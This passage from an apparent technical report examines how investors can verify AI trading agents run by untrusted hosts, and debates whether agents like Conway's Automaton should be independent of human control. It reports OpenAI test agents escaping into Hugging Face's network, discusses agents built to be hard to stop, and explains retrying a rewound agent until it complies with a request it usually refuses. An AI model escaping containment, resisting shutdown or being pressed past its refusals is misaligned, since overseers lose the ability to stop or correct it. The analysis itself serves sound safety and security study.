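She could instead demand signatures from several notaries, as TLSNotary (2023) suggests, so that only one of them has to be honest. This works well for a bank balance but is harder with a language model if each notary needs its own session, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Grigor and colleagues also tested a notary inside a TEE, which made a 32-message conversation 12% slower. Somebody who breaks this TEE may be able to forge proofs but can't read the messages, because the notary never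 has them in readable form.

Finding an independent notary has become harder since VeriTrade's tests. TLSNotary has shut down its free public notary and no longer maintains the software for running one, according to its page *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. A trading firm could run its own copy of the old software, but the investor could not rely on a signature from a notary the firm controls.

In April 2026 the project added a faster method, in which the notary forwards the encrypted messages and the host later proves that they belong to a real session. With this method, the server sees the notary's address instead of the host's and may block it. The method also assumes that nobody can redirect the connection between the notary and the server. TLSNotary is developed by PSE, an Ethereum research group, whose roadmap lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused. If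 a model provider stopped accepting the older version, TLSNotary could no longer produce proofs of that provider's answers.

### Proxies, committees and zero-knowledge proofs

VET accepts other kinds of proof too. Grigor and colleagues compare them roughly as follows:

| Method | Whom the investor has to trust | Time compared with an unproven call | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | The chip's manufacturer and the proxy's program | About the same | The proxy can read everything |
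| Web Proof | The notary | 2 to 5 times as long | Long conversations are slow |
| Committee | A majority of the members | Every member repeats the work | All members must get the same result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematics is sound | 100 to 10,000 times as long | The party that runs the model has to produce the proof |

*A TEE proxy* forwards the agent's messages and signs what passes through it. An attacker who breaks the TEE can also read the passwords in those messages, so VeriTrade uses a proxy only for public market data.

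A committee of operators runs each step several times and takes the majority result, which Hohl thought unrealistic in 1999. Olas' *Threat model* describes such a system for agents. For it to work, at most a third of the copies can be malicious, which means two out of seven. Operators lose a deposit if others prove that they cheated. The owner can still shut the agent down.

The members of a committee may disagree even if all are honest, because a language model's wording is partly random. Switching off the randomness doesn't always make the outputs match. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched it off and sent 100 questions to several online services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how graphics processors calculate. A committee with identical machines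 and software would agree more often, but its members would still receive slightly different prices if they requested them a second apart.

Some systems save work by having one operator run the agent and giving the others a set time to object. This is of little use for a trade that nobody can reverse.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, and links the layers with hashes. For GPT-2-Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, Wang projects a proving time of 14 minutes, or about two minutes if twelve graphics processors share the work.

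Grigor and colleagues illustrate how slow such proofs are with a network of only 61,000 parameters, which needs about 15 seconds. This exaggerates the problem for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. That model is about 115,000 times as large, but the proof takes only 26 times as long. The comparison is rough because the programs differ and the hardware probably does too, but six and a half minutes would be acceptable for a monthly portfolio review. The greater obstacle for VeriTrade is that only Anthropic could produce the proof, since nobody else has Claude's weights.

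### What the proofs cost in time

Grigor and colleagues measured five models with short messages, a request of 500 bytes and an answer of one kilobyte. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 (3.4 times direct) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 (3.7 times) |
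| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 (1.9 times) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 (7.9 times) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 (6.7 times) |

The proxy adds at most about 20% to the response time, and a Web Proof adds roughly 15 to 80% for the first message. Later messages take longer because the agent resends the whole conversation each time, and the notary has to help encrypt all of it.

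The paper's abstract puts the overhead of Web Proofs at "typically under 3×". By the 32nd message, only Claude Sonnet 4.5, of the five models, is below that. The claim is more accurate as an average over the whole conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all 32 messages took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls. The delay at the 32nd message is similar for all five models, between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, so the relative overhead is highest for the models that answer fastest.

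A VeriTrade decision took 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof for the model and 4.2 seconds with a proxy, averaged over 20 runs each. The difference hardly matters to an agent that trades a few times a day. Message size could be a more serious limit, because the researchers' own notary handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, or around 16,000 tokens of English text. An agent with a year of trades in its memory would have to summarise them first.

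### A cheaper model behind the same address

A Web Proof shows which server answered, but not which model produced the answer. If VeriTrade's host asks Anthropic for a cheaper model, the investor will notice, because the request contains the model's name. But if the agent's identity document names a reseller, the reseller can accept a request for an expensive model and pass it to a cheaper one, and the Web Proof will still be valid. Grigor and colleagues measured GPT-4o through such an intermediary, RedPill, so a proof of those sessions would show that the answers came from RedPill, not that they came from OpenAI. A dishonest operator could also set up its own reseller. VET assumes that the services named in the identity document are honest, so it doesn't cover these cases.

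The assumption is doubtful for some of them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at three of the services, using a program that recognises a model by its answers to selected questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The model sold as GPT-5 at two services resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

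Some mismatches do not look like fraud. In four of the 11 cases, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would be unlikely to do this on purpose. Zhang and colleagues say that a match does not prove a model's identity or establish intent. In a test with known models, their program wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services and missed 5% of the dishonest ones.

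A correct match doesn't guarantee quality either. The program identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of the questions in a medical exam correctly through each of them, compared with 84% through Google's own service.

A seller can make detection harder by swapping the model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues tested this with quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, a standard statistical test did no better than chance. Programs trained to tell the two versions apart by their text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

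*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports a more sensitive test. The auditor runs the promised model on her own machine and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. Any unusual settings an honest service might use tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that remain more than three standard deviations from what the model would normally write. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, 200 questions were enough to detect a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Two older tests never detected it in the settings where the company compared them.

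But in one case, where the seller replaced Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, as served by the developer's own platform, the new test never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude.

Such tests can at best show that a service cheats on some of its customers' questions. The investor can't use them to find out which model decided on yesterday's trade. To prove that, the provider would have to produce a zero-knowledge proof or run the model in a TEE. Cai and colleagues found that a TEE reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3%, but only the provider can decide to use one.

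### Authentication and autonomy

VET achieves what Grigor and colleagues call *host-independent authentication*, which means the investor can check that an output came from the declared agent even if the host is malicious. It doesn't achieve what they call *host-independent autonomy*, which also requires that the host can't secretly steer the agent, for instance through timing or by suppressing outputs. They describe this as a goal for future work.

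The host can steer VeriTrade without forging the price, the question or the answer, because the host decides when to query the agent. If the agent tends to sell after a sharp fall, a host that wants it to sell can wait for a brief dip and query it then.

The host can also query Claude repeatedly. Suppose the host owns a token that Claude recommends buying in one out of ten runs. After 22 runs, which take about two minutes at 5.8 seconds per decision, the chance of at least one such recommendation is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. The host then submits that recommendation with its valid proof and deletes the other runs.

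The host can also trade without a proof if it has the signing key and the account doesn't check proofs before it pays. The investor can then find out only afterwards that the trade has no proof.

### The best of ten agents

Selective disclosure can also make a worthless agent look skilled. Suppose a host runs ten copies of VeriTrade, each of which predicts five times whether bitcoin will rise by the next day. All of them are merely guessing. A single copy gets all five right with a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is

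1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27.

If one of the ten copies gets a perfect record, the host publishes that record with its five valid proofs, without mentioning the other nine. All ten copies have the same identity document and therefore the same ID, so the proofs don't show how many copies ran. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one gets a perfect record is 96%.

The value of the record depends on how many copies the host ran, which is hidden from the investor. A good agent that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five out of five. That is about ten times the guesser's 3%, so a perfect record from a single copy would be fairly strong evidence of skill. If the host can choose from ten copies, it will find a perfect record 98% of the time with the good agent and 27% of the time with the guesser, a ratio of less than four. With 100 copies the ratio is close to one, and the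 record is almost no evidence of skill.

The trick is more expensive when the copies trade with real money, because some of them lose it. The losing trades also remain visible on the blockchain, but if each copy has its own account, an outsider may be unable to link those accounts to the host.

### Announcing all runs in advance

Before the first prediction, the host could commit to its runs by publishing on a blockchain the agent's ID, the number of copies, their accounts and the times of all five decisions. The investor would then expect a proof from every copy at each of these times. If the host had announced ten copies and showed her one perfect record, she would know that it was the best of ten.

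She must also count a missing proof as a wrong prediction, even if the host blames a power cut. If she overlooks one missing proof out of five, a guesser needs only four correct predictions, and its chance of a record without visible errors rises from 3% to 19%. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a design that offers some help with such gaps. Each new proof incorporates all the earlier ones, so the host can't remove a losing trade from the middle of a history.

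Neither measure prevents the host from making ten announcements under different names, each for one copy, and later showing only the most successful one. A deposit for each announcement would only raise the cost. The investor can avoid the problem by choosing an account first and ignoring its earlier results, but then she has no track record to guide her choice.

An announced schedule also doesn't stop the host from asking the model 22 times at the scheduled time. The notary could number its sessions for each agent and include the number in its signature. A trade from session 22 that follows one from session 0 would then look suspicious. This works only if the notary counts honestly and the identity document permits no other notary.

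### Old proofs presented as new

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not protect against replay, the reuse of an old proof. Suppose VeriTrade decides on Monday to sell, and the market then recovers. On Thursday the host wants to sell anyway and presents Monday's proof, in which every signature is valid.

They suggest adding timestamps or numbers from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes an unpredictable number. If the request to the model contains Thursday's number, the session can't have taken place before Thursday.

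The number does not rule out a later session. On Friday, the host could use its knowledge of how the market moved, ask the model again with Thursday's number, and pass the answer off as a prediction. To rule this out, the host has to record a hash of each proof on a blockchain before the outcome is known. The account's smart contract can also keep a list of the proofs it has accepted and reject any repeats.

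## Conway's Automaton and whether agents should be independent of their hosts

Even with VeriTrade's proofs, the host decides when and whether the agent runs. On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an agent that was supposed to need no human. He said that it paid for its own computing and improved itself. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the description published with the program's code, calls the agent "sovereign". Conway, Wen's project, sells the servers and the access to language models that an Automaton needs.

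### How the Automaton pays for itself

When a user first starts an Automaton, the program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to register with Conway's cloud service. The user, whom the documentation calls the creator, then names the Automaton and writes its first instruction. After that, the program repeatedly sends the language model a description of the situation, including the remaining credit, and carries out the actions given in the model's reply. It can run commands, set up websites, make payments and edit its own source code.

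When the credit runs low, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If the credit falls further, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income. It stops when the credit reaches zero. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, points out that none of the components was new. Agents already had wallets, timers to wake them, and x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web service without opening an account. Conway combined them in an agent that has to earn its running costs.

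Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for this as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries),

where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week, and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. The last one covers failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

Two figures they cite give an idea of the margin. The developer of the model MiniMax-M2.5 puts its running cost at about one dollar an hour, or 168 dollars a week. An agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts earned about 200 dollars in a week. Running on MiniMax-M2.5 around the clock, that agent would have had about 32 dollars left for the server, tools, fees and retries. The figures come from different systems, and one good week does not show that the income would last. Qu and colleagues think agents can cover their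 costs on some kinds of task, but they note that most benchmarks test isolated tasks rather than months of work in a changing market.

There is little evidence about the Automaton itself. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, Wen said thousands of Automatons were running. He was loading server credits 1,000 dollars at a time, agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his credit cards. This shows demand for computing, but not that the agents could afford it. Wen may have been advancing money that the agents paid back, or subsidising them. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked.

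### What the Automaton depends on

The Automaton generates its wallet key on the machine where it runs and needs the key there to make payments, so whoever administers that machine can copy it. The administrator is the creator on a home computer and Conway on Conway's cloud. The Automaton's documentation mentions neither protected hardware nor a split key. The wallet also serves as the agent's public identity, which the program registers on a blockchain, so a host that copies the key can impersonate the agent and spend its money.

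Conway's cloud offers virtual servers and models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OKX's anonymous post *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* claims that requests to the models pass through a Conway server, and that Conway has not published the code for this server or its payment system. If that is right, Conway can do everything a dishonest model router can, in addition to what it can do as a host.

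| Party | Could read | Could change | Could stop the agent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Logs and every change to the code | The first instruction, and everything else if the agent runs on the creator's machine | Switching off that machine, or no longer topping up an agent that earns too little |
| Conway, if the agent runs on its cloud | Memory, wallet key, and the text sent to the model | Memory, code, the model's answers and the credit balance | Ending the virtual server, or refusing to sell it computing |
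| Model provider | The text of each request | Its answers | Refusing requests |

The program chooses its model according to its credit balance, so Conway could make an agent switch to a weaker model by raising prices or reporting a false balance, without touching the agent's memory.

The documentation also calls the agent's three basic rules "immutable". The first forbids harm and takes priority over staying in operation. The agent is prevented from editing the rules, but they are in a file on the host's disk, so the host can still change them. Moving the program into a TEE would help less than it did for tee_hee_he, because the Automaton can rewrite its own code after the hardware has recorded the original version. An outsider would also need evidence of every later change.

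Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor pays all of the agent's costs. At the second, the agent pays its own costs but depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. The Automaton is at the second level at best. It can start copies of itself, but *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026) reports that the copies also run on servers bought from Conway.

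Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a similar objection two days after the announcement. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that he considered the word "self-sovereign" wrong for an agent that relied on OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on central companies. Unlike most agents, the Automaton doesn't need a person to approve each purchase. This makes it independent of its creator's attention, but its host keeps all six of its powers.

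### The case for independence

Those who think the host should lose these powers start from the principal's interests. Suppose the investor's agent is negotiating to buy a batch of tokens and may pay up to 10,000 dollars. The seller offers the firm that runs the agent 500 dollars for that figure. A contract may forbid the firm to accept, but the investor would probably never find out if it did. If the firm can't read the agent's memory, it can't sell the figure. The same barrier also protects the memory from intruders and court orders.

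The other half of this argument is that developers can impersonate their own agents, and Grigor and colleagues cite cases of this. Cookie describes a less clear case from the week after Wen's announcement, in which somebody took 50,000 dollars in fee income from a related project called $DAIMON. Some observers suspected the developer, but nobody had settled the matter. They would have had less reason to suspect the developer if it had been provable that the developer had no access to the money.

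A second argument concerns the meaning of "autonomous". If a host can rewrite an agent's record of its past actions and sign its payments, an outsider can't attribute any action to the agent's own program. The people behind tee_hee_he therefore held that an agent must have passwords that no human knows. Host-independent autonomy, which Grigor and colleagues set as a goal for future work, would also rule out covert steering.

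Wen's reason is more practical. He thinks current models are capable enough and the obstacle is permission, since a person still has to open the accounts and approve the payments. According to TBPN Digest, he also presents the project as a contribution to safety, because people can watch an open experiment but not a private one. Qu and colleagues add that suspended accounts and changed terms of service are a business risk for anyone who deploys an agent, and that an agent less dependent on any one platform is likely to earn more over time.

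These arguments are strongest against the host's powers to read, alter and sign, and much weaker against its power to stop the agent. An employee whom the company can dismiss still makes her own decisions and writes her own letters. The commercial motive does favour an agent that is hard to stop, but other people may not share the deployer's interest in this.

### The case for keeping control

The case against independence concerns people who never agreed to deal with the agent. If it defrauds them, they need somebody who can stop it and somebody who has to compensate them. Courts currently look to the people behind the software. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the developers of a chatbot. They expect this approach to become harder to apply to an agent that has long been changing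 its own code and strategy, since its behaviour may have little to do with what its developer wrote.

Self-funding also removes an unplanned check on agents. An ordinary agent stops when its owner loses interest and stops paying the bill, but one that covers its own costs may keep working after its owner has lost interest. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. Better training of the model reduces this risk, but they do not expect training to eliminate it.

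Buterin's other objection is that it is bad for the world if AI systems act for longer before people respond to what they do. He made this argument in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He worries that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, agents without human feedback will make irreversible harm more likely. According to Christopher, Buterin also wants Ethereum to provide computation that nobody has to take on trust, together with limits on what agents can spend, so he is not defending the host.

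Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, illustrates the value of an off switch with an incident from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face, without human knowledge or approval. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power.

Ball nevertheless considers agents without a human owner inevitable, and opposes banning all of them. He compares a ban to the war on drugs and expects it to push agents that might have done lawful work into crime. He would give every agent a permanent identifier, linked to a responsible person where there is one. Agents that commit crimes would lose access to the legal economy, and the authorities would freeze their assets. He would also restrict ownerless agents' actions in the physical world, such as buying houses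 or operating a bulldozer.

Ball's argument against a ban is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that lawful work pays well enough to be worth protecting. He expects competition among agents to drive pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level, and thinks crime will sometimes pay much more. On those assumptions, legal status alone would keep few agents from turning to crime. His claim that such agents are inevitable rests partly on people who have told him they intend to release them. Their plans make some attempts likely, but are little evidence of how many agents would earn enough to keep running.

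Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that people might arrange harm and blame it on such an agent. They would therefore make the agent's funds available for compensation and keep its backers liable too, especially if the backers had left out required safeguards.

All these remedies depend on identifying the right party. If a host can sign with an agent's key, it can commit fraud under the agent's identifier, and the authorities will freeze the investor's money for something the host did. Anyone who wants to hold agents or their owners accountable therefore has a reason to prevent hosts from signing with agents' keys. The two camps disagree mainly about who may read the agent's memory and who may stop the agent.

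### An off switch without access to the memory

One compromise is to hide the agent's memory and keys from the host but let the host switch the agent off. Existing TEEs come close to this. For example, the makers of tee_hee_he could cut the power but could not look up its password.

A host in this position has to judge the agent by complaints, public payments and the amount of network traffic, because it can't see the agent's plans. This is often enough to act on. If ten people report that the agent has cheated them and the payments are on a public blockchain, the host doesn't need to read the agent's memory before stopping the machine. But the host would miss a fraud that the victims haven't noticed yet.

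More awkwardly, the host can use an off switch to steer the agent. Suppose the firm wants the trading agent to keep its bitcoin, and can tell from the pattern of traffic when a sale is coming. The firm can pause the machine before each sale and resume it an hour later, when the price has changed and the agent may decide differently. If it does this before all 40 sales the agent would have made in a year, the investor sees an agent that hardly ever sells.

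The remedy is to let the host stop the agent but not resume it. The smart contract that holds the money could require a signed signal from the agent every ten minutes and, if one is missed, block all trades until the investor reopens the account with her own key. The firm can then prevent one sale, and she learns about it immediately. However, a genuine power cut also locks the account, every signal costs a small blockchain fee, and the firm can still delay a trade by a few minutes without missing a signal. A shorter interval would reduce the delay but cause more false alarms.

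After a harmful act, someone also has to find out what happened, and the evidence may be in memory that the host can't read. The agent could encrypt its records so that opening them requires any two of three parties, such as the investor, an auditor and an arbitrator. The host would not be one of the three. A court could order two of them to open the records. People who want agents to be answerable will see this as the purpose of the arrangement, but it is a serious weakness for a principal who fears her own government. The records also need a copy elsewhere, because a host that can't read a disk can still erase it.

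### Several parties who can stop but not spend

The other compromise takes the off switch away from the host as well, or at least gives one to somebody else, most obviously the principal. Some wallets already separate the principal from the agent. TON Docs' *Agentic wallet contracts* describes accounts on the TON blockchain that store the owner's address and a different public key for the agent, though the contracts were a developer preview without a security audit. In Crossmint's design, the owner's key that stops the agent also controls the money, so anyone who steals it gets control of both.

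A contract can divide these powers further. The agent's key would permit trades within the limits, and a separate stop key would only freeze the account. A frozen account could pay out only to the investor's own address, so a thief with the stop key could not take anything.

The thief could still cause a loss. If the account holds 50,000 dollars in bitcoin and the price falls by 10% during a one-day freeze, the investor loses 5,000 dollars that the agent might have saved. A competitor might pay for that, which is an argument for requiring several people to agree. Suppose there are five stewards. Each has a 5% chance of giving in to a bribe to stop the agent, and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

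| Stewards needed to stop the agent | Bribery succeeds | Stewards can't stop it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A high threshold makes sense for spending money or approving new code because a wrong decision may be irreversible. A wrongful stop usually does less damage, so two of five may be a reasonable threshold for stopping the agent. The contract could also let any one steward freeze the account for an hour, after which it reopens unless a second steward agrees to the freeze. Each steward would get only a few such freezes a year, to prevent one from freezing the account repeatedly.

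The principal should not be the only person who can stop the agent, because she may profit from the harm it does. If the trading agent manipulates the price of a small token, the investor gains and other traders lose. Liability of the kind Qu and colleagues propose would give her a reason to intervene, but only if she expects somebody to trace the agent to her. A steward with no share in the profits is a better safeguard for outsiders. If an Automaton's creator has lost interest, a steward or the host may be the only one left to stop it.

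Freezing an account also doesn't switch off the program. An agent that costs one dollar an hour to run and has 30 dollars of prepaid credit can keep running for 30 hours after the freeze, and it can send fraudulent emails the whole time. Freezing an agent's assets, as Ball proposes, would therefore be too slow on its own to stop harm that doesn't involve the agent's money.

They may also be impossible to carry out. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet on the blockchain itself, so a freeze works only if the account's contract provides for it or somebody controls the currency. Automatons pay in USDC, a digital coin tied to the dollar. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze an Automaton's USDC but cannot read its memory or spend its money. However, neither the creator nor the agent's customers chose Circle for that role.

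## The risks that no technical measure removes

Stewards and stop keys divide control of an agent among more people, but somebody still has to own the machine, supply its electricity and obey the law of the country it stands in. The powers that remain after all the measures described so far come from four sources:

| Source of the power | What the host can still do | Prospect of a remedy | Who remains exposed |
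|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in engineering | Learn decisions from repeated ciphertexts, forge attestations from AMD's Milan processors, rewind an agent that has no trusted counter | Good, though sometimes only with new processors | Anyone whose agent runs on today's machines |
| Physical possession | Attach equipment to the memory, open the chip, destroy the disk | Partial, because better hardware only raises the cost | Mainly principals whose operator owns the machine |
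| Supply of electricity and inputs | Stop or slow the agent, delay its messages, choose what it learns about the outside world | None on a single host | Everyone, but less so principals who can pay for several independent hosts |
| Authority | Carry out an order to hand over data, change the software or shut it down | None, though people can divide the authority or move it elsewhere | Anyone who depends on a person or company that has to obey orders |

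Strictly speaking, an engineering flaw isn't a residual risk, since it can be repaired. But an investor who deposits 50,000 dollars today is exposed to the flaws in current processors, even if the next generation fixes them. Flaws are also hard to distinguish from design choices. Intel chose deterministic memory encryption to protect more memory, and it may choose differently next time.

The risk from physical possession may shrink, because no law of physics prevents a chip from keeping its key secret from its owner. Asad and colleagues see a first step in AMD's firmware, which now reports in its attestations that it has checked for duplicate memory addresses. But an owner can work on the machine for years, and neither Intel nor AMD promises that its server processors will withstand this. An investor has to worry about a dishonest technician if her agent runs at a large cloud company, and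 about the firm itself if the firm keeps the server in its own office.

No technical measure can remove the host's control over electricity and inputs. A program does nothing by itself, as Farmer and colleagues noted in 1996, and encryption cannot make a processor run without current. Legal authority over agents also remains, because many people would want a court to be able to stop an agent that defrauds them.

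### Stopping, starving and delaying

A single host can stop an agent, whatever the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, the host can also pause a protected machine, move it to other hardware and resume it at any time.

Starving the agent of resources is harder to notice than stopping it completely. The hypervisor decides how much processor time, memory and bandwidth each virtual machine gets, so the cloud company could give the trading agent a tenth of its usual share. If the agent runs its own model, a decision that normally takes ten seconds would take about 100, and from the outside this looks like a busy server. Forough and colleagues point out that protected hardware also adds dependencies, such as attestation services, which a cloud operator can delay. An agent that needs a fresh attestation to get its payment key can't pay anyone until the attestation arrives.

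The host can also reorder messages, a possibility that Grigor and colleagues explicitly include in their assumptions. Suppose the agent has a standing offer on an exchange to buy half a bitcoin at 60,000 dollars. It sends a cancellation, then a new offer at 58,000. If the host holds back only the cancellation while the price falls to 58,000, the agent buys twice. If the agent numbered its messages consecutively, the exchange could refuse the new offer until the cancellation arrived, but the host could then block both messages by holding back the cancellation.

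Many protections give the host more ways to stop an agent. An agent that refuses an altered memory file or an unsigned price avoids acting on false data, but it may stop working altogether. Stopping is usually the better outcome, but some of the ways a host can cause it look like ordinary faults.

### Seven hosts, two of them dishonest

The usual remedy is to run copies of the agent on several hosts. An agent that has to tolerate *f* bad hosts needs 3*f* + 1 hosts in total, so tolerating two bad hosts requires seven. The one-third limit in the threat model published by Olas reflects this general rule.

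The rule follows from two requirements. The copies must be able to decide with five votes, because two hosts may stay silent, and they must never approve two contradictory decisions, such as "sell everything" and "hold". Any two groups of five hosts out of seven share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7). At most two of these are dishonest, so at least one is honest and won't vote for both decisions. With only six hosts, the copies would have to decide with four votes, and two groups of four may share only two members. Both could be dishonest and vote for both decisions.

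Suppose the account also requires five of seven key shares for a payment. The result depends on how many hosts work together against the investor:

| Dishonest hosts | What they can do together |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Cause short delays, and read the memory of their own copies unless a TEE prevents it |
| 3 or 4 | Stop the agent, or get the honest hosts to approve contradictory decisions |
| 5 or more | Take the money |

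Even two dishonest hosts have more influence than the table suggests if the agent uses a language model. The copies seldom produce identical text, so a practical system might let one copy at a time propose a trade while the others check it against the investor's rules. If the hosts take turns, two dishonest ones make two of every seven proposals, and the others will approve any bad trade that the rules permit. The copies could instead vote on whether to buy, sell or hold. This limits the dishonest hosts to two votes, but the honest copies may fail to reach five votes when the decision is close.

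With replication, the investor no longer has to trust a single host but must still trust that not too many will collude. Three of the seven hosts are enough to stop the agent. If each has a 5% chance of turning against the investor, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.4%, far below 5%. But suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that affects all seven at once, such as a flaw in their common software or an order to the firm that hired them. The total risk rises to about 1.4%, most of it from the common event, and adding hosts would hardly lower it. Choosing hosts with different owners, software and countries helps more, and no company should run more than two of the seven.

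The deposits that Olas requires deter operators from making false statements more than from staying silent, because a silent host leaves no signed message and its silence looks like a network fault. The agent's owner also pays a deposit, but Olas assumes that the owner is honest.

Small agents may not be able to afford several copies. The developer of MiniMax-M2.5 puts the cost of running its model at one dollar an hour. At that price, one copy would cost 168 dollars a week and seven would cost 1,176. An agent that earns 200 dollars a week could pay for one copy at most.

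### Rewinding and trusted counters

A program has *state continuity* if it always resumes from its latest state after an interruption. Encryption and signatures can't provide this, because an old copy of the agent's memory was genuine when the agent saved it and is still correctly encrypted. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage system for confidential virtual machines, points out that a host can restore old model weights as well as old records, and so bring back a weakness that somebody had already removed.

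The standard defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number that can go up but never down. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the basic method, which would work like this for the trading agent:

1. The counter stands at 41. The agent has just made a payment and wants to save its new state.
2. It raises the counter to 42 and encrypts the state together with the number 42.
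3. The host restarts the agent from an older copy, which contains the number 41.
4. The agent reads the counter, finds 42 and refuses to continue.

The host can cut the power after the agent raises the counter to 42 but before it saves the new state. The newest saved state then contains 41, so the agent rejects it even though it is genuine, and may never start again. If the agent saves first and raises the counter afterwards, it has to accept a state that is one step ahead of the counter. The host can then cut the power after each save, before the counter goes up, restart the agent from state 41 several times with different inputs, and keep whichever state 42 it prefers.

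A good place for the counter is also hard to find. Some Intel processors with SGX have built-in counters, as do Trusted Platform Modules, but *CRISP* (2024) calls both too slow and too short-lived for practical use. Sommer and colleagues report that the SGX counters take 60 to 250 milliseconds per step and wear out within days. Confidential virtual machines have no such counter. A counter inside one processor also complicates moving the agent to another machine, because the counter's value has to move too.

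The counter therefore has to be kept by an outside party that the host doesn't control. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites a line of research on this problem, from Memoir in 2011 to ROTE in 2017 and Nimble in 2023. ROTE keeps copies of the counters on several machines, so the investor again has to trust that not too many of them will collude. But replicating a counter is much safer than replicating a whole agent, because the other machines hold only numbers and nobody can steal a year of conversations from them.

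According to Sommer and colleagues, existing services of this kind need 1 to 76 milliseconds for each step. Their system saves time by confirming many changes together, at intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds. If the host cuts the power between confirmations, the agent loses everything since the last one. Even a quarter of a second is long enough to send a payment. The agent should therefore wait for the confirmation before it pays, so that it can't lose its record of a payment that the bank has processed.

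The outside party also has to check which program it is serving, because the host could otherwise connect the genuine counter to an altered version of the agent. Sommer and colleagues therefore release the storage keys and the counter only after attestation, which takes about 188 milliseconds. These measures prevent the host from rewinding the agent unnoticed, but the host can still force the agent to stop by cutting its connection to the counter.

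### Asking a hundred times

Rewinding is particularly useful against an agent that usually refuses. Suppose the host wants the trading agent to approve a new payee, and the agent yields to this demand in 2% of attempts. An agent with a memory might become suspicious after the third request and alert the investor. The host can prevent this by restoring the agent after each refusal, so that every request seems to be the first. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

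1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If an agent refuses a request 98 times out of 100 in a test, a host who can restore it at will and try again needs only 35 attempts for an even chance that it complies at least once. A high refusal rate is therefore little reassurance about such an agent.

The attempts may not be independent. The 2% figure could mean that the agent yields by chance to any wording once in 50 times. It could also mean that the agent always yields to one wording in 50 and never to the others. In that case, repeating a single request 100 times gains the host nothing, but the host can try 100 different wordings. Switching off the model's randomness doesn't reliably protect the agent either, because its output can still vary between runs.

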